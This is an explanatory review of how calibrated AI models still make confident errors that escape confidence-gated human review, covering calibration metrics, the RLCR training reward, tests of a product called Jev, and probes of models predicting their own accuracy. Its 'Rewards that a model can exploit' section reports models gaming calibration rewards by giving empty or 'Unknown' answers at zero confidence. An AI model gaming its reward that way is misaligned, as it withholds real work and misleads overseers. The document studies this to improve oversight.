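# Confident errors that remain after AI models are trained to be calibrated

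## Calibration, confidence and the errors it leaves

An AI model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about eighty of every hundred answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Developers want this because people cannot check everything a model produces. Instead, people act on answers above some confidence level and send the rest to a reviewer. But nobody reviews the answers given at 99% confidence, and about one in a hundred of those is wrong even when the model is calibrated.

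A *confident error* is a wrong answer whose confidence is above the level at which anyone would check it. Earlier researchers called these errors "unknown unknowns". The *overseer* is the person or system that decides which outputs to check and checks them. *Residual risk* is the expected harm from errors that get past both training and review.

### Where the number comes from

Confidence here means a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely its answer is to be right. An image classifier produces this number directly because it assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Confidence is harder to measure in language models, which write free text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, including that many different sentences can express the same answer and that training on human feedback distorts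 a model's probabilities. Researchers get the number from token probabilities, from a confidence estimate the model writes out, or from how well repeated samples agree.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability that the model would write that exact answer, which is not quite the probability that the answer is true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a question about the capital of Germany has many correct wordings, which share the probability between them. Long answers also get tiny products, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. The choice of which tokens to use matters too. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land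 Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that the probability of the least probable token in a number was a good indicator of a misreading. On index pages, the first token's probability was close to useless, because the misread digit is often further along.

The model can also state its confidence as a percentage or in words. This *stated confidence* requires no access to the model's internals, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that it is usually all a user sees. It can be very crude. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small open model score 10,705 of its own answers, and the model used only eight different numbers.

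To measure agreement, researchers ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the same answer comes back. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) drew ten answers to each multiple-choice question and took the share that matched the most common one. Ten samples can only measure agreement in steps of 10%, so an answer that the model would repeat 95% of the time and one that it would repeat 99.99% of the time will both often score 100%. More samples give a finer scale but require more computation. Yang and colleagues estimate that methods that generate repeatedly need 2 to 20 times as much computation as a single answer, or more.

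A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ for the same answer. Either can be well calibrated when the other is not, so the claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless it specifies which one.

### Measuring the match

Written out, calibration is the condition

P(right | confidence = c) = c, for every value of c.

It concerns groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, and calibration gives no guarantee about it.

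Researchers usually summarise the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy as the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. Changing the bins can change the ECE.

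Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that accurate neural networks of the time were overconfident, unlike those of a decade earlier. Dividing one image classifier's raw scores by a single fitted number cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of its predicted labels.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between confidence and outcome, averaged over answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At confidence 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so ten such answers with one mistake average 0.09. If the true chance of being right is q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right, so the Brier score can also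 serve as a training reward.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half. For example, if the right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

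Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outside tests provide some. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Brier scores, where lower is better, ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A model that answered "0.5" every time would score 0.25.

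### Calibrated and useless for triage

A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. However, its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. An overseer with time to check only a third of the answers can't use these scores to decide which ones to check.

Another model could also be right 70% of the time but give a confidence of 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one. Its ECE would be 0.43, which is very poor, but its AUROC would be 1, so an overseer who checked every answer below 0.55 would catch every mistake.

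Real systems come close to these extreme cases. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57. They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether each answer was right. The probe had an ECE of 0.22, about three times worse, but an AUROC of 0.88. If 90% of the answers accepted without review had to be right, 85.5% of all answers could be accepted using the probe, and none could be accepted using stated confidence.

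Rescaling would not have fixed the stated confidence, because a rule that always maps higher confidence to higher confidence corrects the numbers without changing the order of the answers. Alves and Vermeersch reduced the probe's ECE to 0.006 this way, and its AUROC did not change. Grimbly found the same limit with exam questions in 16 African languages, where token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much less well than in English (AUROC 0.60 against 0.82). If a model had to keep to its English error rate, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average. Rescaling the confidence for each language improved calibration but did not change that share. Grimbly notes that the questions may be harder for the models in those languages, but a deployer would face the same 7.6% limit whatever the cause.

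A model can also be badly overconfident yet still rank problems usefully by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 0.617, but it settled only nine problems. The estimates were very poor as probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.351, but their AUROC was 0.714, so the ranking would have helped someone choose which problems to give the model first.

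### What review leaves behind

In confidence-based review, answers at or above a confidence threshold take effect, and answers below it go to the overseer. In the following example, which makes the overseer's job as easy as possible, the models are perfectly calibrated, the threshold is 0.95, and the overseer corrects every error below it.

| Confidence | Current model: answers | Current model: errors | Better model: answers | Better model: errors |
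|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700,000 | 7,000 | 900,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.90 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.50 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 77,000 | 1,000,000 | 27,000 |

The current model makes 77,000 errors. The overseer checks 300,000 answers and corrects 70,000 of them, leaving 7,000 errors, all of them confident. The better model makes 27,000 errors, about a third as many, but 9,000 remain after the overseer's checks.

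The better model is working correctly, but more errors go unreviewed because it has moved 200,000 answers from the doubtful tiers into the 0.99 tier, where each is more likely to be right but nobody checks it. For a calibrated model, the expected number of surviving errors is the sum of (1 − c) over the unreviewed answers, where c is the model's confidence in each answer. This sum can grow while the total number of errors falls. In the example, the share of all errors that are confident rises from 9% to 33%.

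The comparison is arguably unfair to the better model, which also saves the overseer 200,000 checks. If the overseer spent those checks on randomly chosen answers from the 0.99 tier, they would find about 2,000 errors and leave 7,000, the same number the current model leaves for the same labour. But the extra checks would find only one error per hundred answers, compared with nearly one in four in the old review queue, and an organisation that adopted the model to save on review is unlikely to keep paying for them. Moving the threshold would not help either, because all the confident answers have the same confidence of 0.99.

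Munim and colleagues describe a working system of this kind. Their model reads handwritten land registers in Bangladesh, where one wrong digit attaches a plot to the wrong record. A page gets only a quick check if the model's confidence in every field is at least 0.99. In a test on pages from the registers' index, 2,702 pages qualified for the quick check and 19 of them were wrong, while 97.2% of all wrong pages went to full review. This is a good filter by ordinary standards. Catching the 19 wrong pages then depends on a reviewer, who can confirm a page with a single key, and a second person, who approves the record.

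Alves and Vermeersch's probe let more through. With the threshold set so that 95% of accepted answers were right, it accepted 62% of all answers. The errors it accepted made up about 3% of all answers and roughly a sixth of the model's mistakes. A threshold can also become less reliable on new data. One that gave 95% accuracy on familiar kinds of question gave 88% on six new datasets. Alves and Vermeersch advise people to review a fraction of the high-confidence answers as well, partly to detect such drops in accuracy.

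Some confident errors would be easy to correct if the model reconsidered them. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a model that judges other models' answers and reconsiders a verdict only when its confidence is low. When its developers forced it to reconsider its confident verdicts too, it corrected some of the wrong ones.

### A bad group inside a good average

A calibrated model's confident errors can be concentrated in a small group of answers, rather than spread evenly at one in every hundred as in the discussion so far. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers at 0.98 confidence and 2,000 of them are wrong, as calibration requires. The model might always be right on 90% of these answers and right only 80% of the time on the other 10%. All 2,000 errors then fall in a group of 10,000 answers, where one in five is wrong, but the model gives these answers the same 0.98 confidence as the rest.

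*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) examines the *grouping loss*, the part of the Brier score that comes from giving the same confidence to cases with different true chances. In its example of a calibrated cancer-risk score, 60% of the patients who score 0.6 have cancer, but everyone in one subgroup has it and only 20% in another do. The Brier score also includes a calibration part and an irreducible part that no model could remove. Suppose a model gives 0.98 confidence to a set of answers, of which 90% are certain to be right and 10% each have a 0.8 chance of being right. The calibration part is 0, the grouping part is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036, and the irreducible part is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016, for a total of 0.0196. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 because it measures only the calibration part.

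*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a trained method that finds groups of inputs on which a model's confidence is too high or too low, without requiring anyone to define the groups in advance. The method was applied to twelve language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst group exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06, and that group held 41% of the test examples on average. The models were underconfident on some of the groups, which wastes an overseer's time but lets no extra errors through.

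In the land registers, 99.3% of the pages that passed were correct overall, but the figure was below 99% in 5 of the 15 test villages. Munim and colleagues found no threshold that reached 99% in every village and still let a useful share of pages pass. For a new village, they recommend a stricter threshold and an audit of the pages that got only a quick check.

An overseer with a calibrated model thus knows roughly how many confident errors to expect on familiar material, but very little else about them. Nine cases, most of them experiments, give evidence about which errors stay confident after training, who can cause them, and how to find them.

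## A language model rewarded for reporting its confidence accurately

A direct way to calibrate a language model is to reward it during training for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to each question, a program scores each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the *reward*, usually depends only on whether the answer is right. In RLCR, it also depends on the model's stated confidence.

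On questions similar to its training questions, the RLCR model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It still got 38% of these questions wrong, and its confidence predicted only moderately well which answers were wrong.

### Why ordinary training favours confident guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. They prove that this alone leads a model to write false statements, even if the text contains none.

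The proof uses the model as a judge of statements. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every statement it could write, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by calling statements above a certain probability true and the rest false. Suppose this classifier faces a test made up of half true statements and half random, plausible errors. Then, approximately,

share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of test statements it misclassifies.

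The exact bound subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. One is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, which is small for a subject like birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The other measures a kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. Because this term is subtracted, better calibration raises a pretrained model's minimum error rate.

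Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks get models that guess.

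Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning uses the same scoring as its reward and ignores stated confidence, so the training does not correct a model for claiming to be certain. After such training, Damani and colleagues' model gave almost every answer a confidence between 0.9 and 1. On unfamiliar datasets, the answers it gave with a confidence of 0.8 to 0.9 were right only about 30% of the time.

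Reinforcement learning also makes token probabilities too extreme. Xie, Liu and Yao (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026) explain that pretraining matches a model's probabilities to frequencies in text, whereas reinforcement learning keeps shifting probability towards any answer that scores even slightly better than the rest, until the model is nearly certain of it. They reversed much of this effect in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by training it to imitate correct examples after reinforcement learning. The ECE of its token-based confidence fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and the AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

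### A reward for the answer and the confidence

An RLCR model reasons about the question, writes an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = 1[right] − (q − 1[right])²,

where 1[right] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At a confidence of 0.9, that is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one.

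If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The stated confidence q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise. So the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns it p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, while one with a 0.5 chance earns 0.25.

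The same reward also follows from the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe this remedy as a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. The RLCR reward exactly equals the model's total score across a set of these quizzes, one for every t between 0 and 1, each with weight 2(1 − t). The model answers each quiz whose t is below its stated confidence and abstains from the rest.

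The logarithmic score is another standard way to reward accurate probabilities, but it does not work in place of the Brier score. With it, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), where q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 10% chance of being right, and the model accurately states a confidence of 0.1. The reward is −1.30 if the answer is right and −0.11 if it is wrong, so the model is penalized more for being right. It would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0, and earn a reward of 0. A certainly wrong answer also earns more on average for every other question on which the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

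A larger bonus for correctness reduces the range of questions with this problem but cannot eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the confidence q approaches 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so under RLCR a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence. At a confidence of 0.1, for example, the reward is 0.19 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one.

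### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked evidence it needed.

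The table gives results on 1,000 test questions with both relevant paragraphs included. The last column gives the average result on six other datasets, which cover general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
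| Ordinary reinforcement learning, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, second model trained to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE rose only to 0.09. When they asked the ordinarily trained model to write such an analysis, its ECE was still 0.34.

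However, most of the fall in the Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, could have come from lowering the model's confidence overall. A model with the same accuracy that stated a confidence of 0.621 for every answer would score 0.235.

The AUROC matters more to an overseer, and RLCR's was only 0.69. The ordinarily trained model's token probabilities were terribly calibrated but had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.72, so RLCR would not have helped someone who only wanted to rank these answers for review. It would have helped on the other datasets, where its AUROC averaged 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities.

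RLCR separated right from wrong answers better on test questions with missing paragraphs, where its AUROC was 0.80. A missing paragraph is a visible reason for doubt, and the model was trained on many examples with such gaps. It seems to have more difficulty detecting its errors when all the evidence is present.

The average ECE of 0.21 on other datasets combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. Most of that error must be overconfidence, because a model with 12% accuracy has little room to be underconfident. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, most of which must be underconfidence. The model may have carried over middling confidence from its training questions, of which it could answer somewhat under half. The overconfidence on SimpleQA harms the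 overseer because it makes wrong answers look safer than they are. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question from unfamiliar datasets, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers tended to add up to more than 1.

RLCR did less well when Lee and Lee (2026) tested it later in *RL-ARC*, using it to train the same base model on mathematics. On six mathematics benchmarks, including recent competition problems, the model's ECE was 0.22 and its AUROC 0.58, whereas Damani and colleagues had reported 0.10 and 0.67 on three mostly easier benchmarks. On other subjects its AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. Lee and Lee were promoting a rival method, but with this base model it separated right from wrong answers little better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.60 on mathematics and 0.54 elsewhere. Starting from the newer Qwen3-8B helped more, raising RLCR's AUROC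 to 0.76 on mathematics and 0.66 elsewhere.

### Why some wrong answers keep a high confidence

The RLCR reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the chance of being right, but that chance depends on which questions the model can tell apart. Suppose a hundred questions look alike to the model and it answers 95 of them correctly. It maximizes its average reward by stating 0.95 for all hundred. The 95 right answers then earn 0.9975 each and the five wrong ones lose 0.9025 each, for an average reward of 0.9025 per question. Stating 0.5 for all of them would reduce each loss to 0.25, but the average would fall to 0.70. Even when the reward works as intended, the five wrong answers keep their 0.95 because the model cannot tell them from the rest.

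Training could in principle teach the model to find a difference, but the incentive is weak. If the model learned to separate its right and wrong answers perfectly, its average reward on a group like this would rise from p² to p, a gain of p(1 − p). That gain is 0.25 when half the answers are right, 0.0475 when 95% are, and 0.0099 when 99% are. The incentive to find errors is therefore weakest in the group with the highest accuracy, which is the group nobody checks. The reward also does not determine which features of a question the model uses to set its confidence.

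Damani and colleagues plot accuracy against confidence but give no figure for the error rate among the most confident answers. That rate could be high even with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, because ECE weights each confidence group by its size. For example, suppose a tenth of the answers had an average confidence of 0.95 but only 65% of them were right. If the model was perfectly calibrated on the rest, the ECE would be 0.03.

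### Rewards that a model can exploit

The correctness term in the RLCR reward is essential. Damani and colleagues continued training a model with 63% accuracy, using the Brier score as the only reward, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so it was perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score and an ECE of 0.

When a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, the Brier score alone gives an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. This collapse happens because it is easier for the model to give an answer that is certainly wrong than one that is certainly right.

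Tan and colleagues compared a wider range of rewards on three small open models and four datasets. They call a reward hackable if a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrongly or giving up. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
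| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier term was enough to reduce accuracy. If the model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward becomes p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model gets more reward by giving up on those questions. As this predicts, the proportional loss of accuracy was largest on the hard questions. Some models came to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These answers aren't confident errors, but they leave the overseer with all the work on the questions where help would be most useful.

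A hackable reward does not always make accuracy collapse. Damani and colleagues also trained a model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score plus a correctness term, and the model reached 59.5% accuracy, only slightly below RLCR's. But in a toy task where even the best prediction was usually wrong, the same reward drove accuracy to zero.

A reward can penalize confident errors more heavily than RLCR does and still encourage correct answers. In one of Tan and colleagues' designs, a right answer given with confidence q receives a reward of q, and a wrong one receives q + ln(1 − q). A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence receives −3.62, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. Such rewards moved models away from overconfidence. Accuracy held up on one mathematics dataset, but accuracy on the easy questions of a harder dataset was only 33%, compared with 51% under RLCR. A heavier penalty gives the model more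 reason to avoid high confidence, but no new information about which of its answers are wrong.

### Jev, a product sold on its calibration

The company TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026. A program sends Jev some material, a question and a list of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The program can then act on confident answers and send the other questions to a person or a larger model.

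TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that TypeSafe has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the method resembles RLCR. TypeSafe's own evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two frontier models. If both models made the same mistake, Jev would score well by repeating it.

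Outside researchers have tested Jev against human labels. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. This is a good result overall, but calibration varied greatly by task. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its calibration was worst where its accuracy was low, with an ECE of 0.279 on a dataset about emotions.

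The accuracy of Jev's most confident answers varied just as much. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which compared Jev with other classifiers, found that Jev had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.020 on requests to a virtual assistant. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labeled for hate speech, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 on 45.5% of the posts, and only 67.4% of those answers were right. About 15 of every 100 posts got a confident wrong answer, compared with between eight and nine for a conventional classifier trained on that dataset.

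Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among people about what counts as hateful. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested an unnamed commercial model of the same type on 142,658 online comments. When it gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of human raters agreed. Its confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided people most, so an overseer who relied on it would get no warning that a decision was contested.

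In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) examined what happens when software accepts every answer above a confidence threshold. They tested Jev and an open model called Laya, mainly on short requests to a virtual assistant. Confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96. But Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and it gave one option a probability of exactly 1.00 in about three quarters of its answers. An overseer cannot rank those answers by confidence, even after rescaling the probabilities.

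Choosing the threshold was also difficult. A simple method is to take a sample of answers and pick the lowest threshold that reaches the target accuracy. In 147 of 190 evaluations, this method did not reliably meet the target on new data. A stricter method, which leaves a margin for chance, reliably met it in all 190, but the margin means checking many answers. Under one such rule, promising 99% accuracy requires at least 298 accepted answers in the sample, all of them correct.

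Even a carefully set confidence threshold is reliable only on material like the sample used to set it. Brom and Weigang set one for 95% accuracy on English requests, then gave Jev the same kind of request in 51 other language versions. Accuracy stayed at 95% or above in only eight of them. Ordinary typing mistakes also pushed accuracy below the target of a threshold set on clean text. Jev's answers also depend on how the options are worded. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no" changed about half of them.

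*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a smaller test by a software company, in which Jev did the routine task of sorting customer messages into 77 categories. Jev gave a confidence of 1.0 to 41% of its answers, and 97.5% of those were right, so about 13 answers that it presented as certain were wrong. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. For 6.2% of all the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0, so a program that fell back on Jev's second choice would not have found the right answer either.

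### Calibration figures for frontier models

Yadav also asked 14 frontier models to state the probability that a comment was toxic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had the lowest ECEs, at 0.050 and 0.054. The ECE was 0.072 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.128 for Grok 4.6, 0.132 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.173 for Claude Sonnet 5. These models are newer than those in *ConfidenceBench*, but their developers have since released newer ones.

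The Brier scores ranged from 0.133 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.236 for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since 59% of the comments were toxic by majority vote, a model that always answered 0.59 would have scored 0.242, only slightly worse than those two Claude models.

The test used only 56 comments, so small differences between models mean little. It is also far too small to measure confident errors. A perfectly calibrated model that gave all 56 answers at 99% confidence would make about 0.56 errors on average.

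## Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Under a reward like RLCR's, a model stays highly confident in a wrong answer if it cannot tell it from the right answers around it. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated what models use to tell right answers from wrong ones by training ten language models to predict their own accuracy. On unfamiliar topics, the predictions mostly followed how strongly a model favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right.

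### Predicting accuracy before answering

The ten are open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They answered multiple-choice questions from three collections: about 12,000 on academic subjects (mostly sciences), about 120,000 on medicine, and 120,000 computer-generated arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. The medical questions had four options. The academic and arithmetic collections each came in a four-option and a ten-option version, which made five datasets.

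Each model answered without writing out any reasoning. Yax and colleagues read the probability it gave to every option and defined its accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option, so a probability of 0.3 counted as an accuracy of 0.3.

The researchers attached a probe to the end of the network to produce the confidence. It reads the activations after the model has processed the question and options but before it answers, and outputs a number from 0 to 1. Training adjusted the probe and a small set of extra weights inside the network to reduce the squared difference between this number and the accuracy. The extra weights were used only to produce the confidence, and the answers came from the original model. Training therefore couldn't improve the match by changing the answers, which it can do under RLCR.

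Yax and colleagues held back whole topics for testing: ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases in medicine, and computer science, history and philosophy in the academic set. In arithmetic they held back multiplication by a one-digit number, but the models trained on multiplication by longer numbers and on addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers, so the arithmetic test was much closer to its training material than the other tests were to theirs.

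### Equally consistent, right or wrong

The experiment compares the trained confidence with accuracy and with *output consistency*, which measures how far a model's probabilities concentrate on a few options. For M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M,

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

H is the entropy of the probabilities. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and ln M when every option has the same share, so consistency runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete preference). Researchers can calculate consistency exactly when the list of options is fixed, but with free text they have to estimate a similar measure by sampling a model's answer repeatedly.

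The table gives four examples for a question with options A to D.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Correct option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | any | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same consistency because the formula does not use the correct answer. Suppose a model has many questions like these, and its favoured option is right on 80% of them. If the probe can detect only consistency, its squared error is lowest when it outputs the group's average accuracy, 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78. The probe then also outputs 0.78 for the questions where the favoured option is wrong, although the model's accuracy on those is 0.01.

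### High confidence in reliably wrong answers

Before training, Yax and colleagues asked each model to write its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy, averaging 0.04 on the test topics (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy averaged 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset.

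For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence on the medical test correlated 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency. A plot of its confidence against its accuracy is U-shaped, with confidence higher where accuracy is near 0 or 1 than in the middle. The model reliably picks a wrong option on the questions where its accuracy is near 0, and someone reviewing only the low-confidence answers would miss many of these errors.

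The confidence also never fell below 0.25, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, although the model did worse than that on many questions. We would expect this from a probe that detects only consistency. A model with no preference has an accuracy of 0.25, and a stronger preference raises its average accuracy as long as the favoured option is right more often than chance. To output 0.05, the probe would need evidence that the favoured option is wrong.

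The four-option arithmetic test gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The model gave the correct option an average probability of only 45%, so it had many errors to identify, and its trained confidence was low on the errors it made consistently.

Most of the ten models followed this pattern. On the academic and medical tests, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency, and on the arithmetic tests it was 0.27 higher.

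### How far accuracy tracking reaches

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets to see whether the arithmetic result arose because models can detect their errors in arithmetic, or only because the test questions resembled the training questions. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but they tracked consistency on academic and medical questions. Models trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency on all five datasets, including arithmetic. The subject alone therefore does not explain the result, because models had to train on arithmetic to recognise the mistakes they consistently made there.

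They also measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from the training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. As the distance increased, confidence tended to be closer to consistency and further from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation pools arithmetic with the other subjects, so some of it may come from differences between subjects rather than from distance.

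The order of learning supports the same conclusion. Early in training on academic or medical questions, confidence followed consistency on both the training and test questions. With more training, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The extra training seems to have taught the network which particular questions the model gets wrong, which didn't help on held-out topics such as ophthalmology. In arithmetic, confidence began to follow accuracy almost immediately on both sets.

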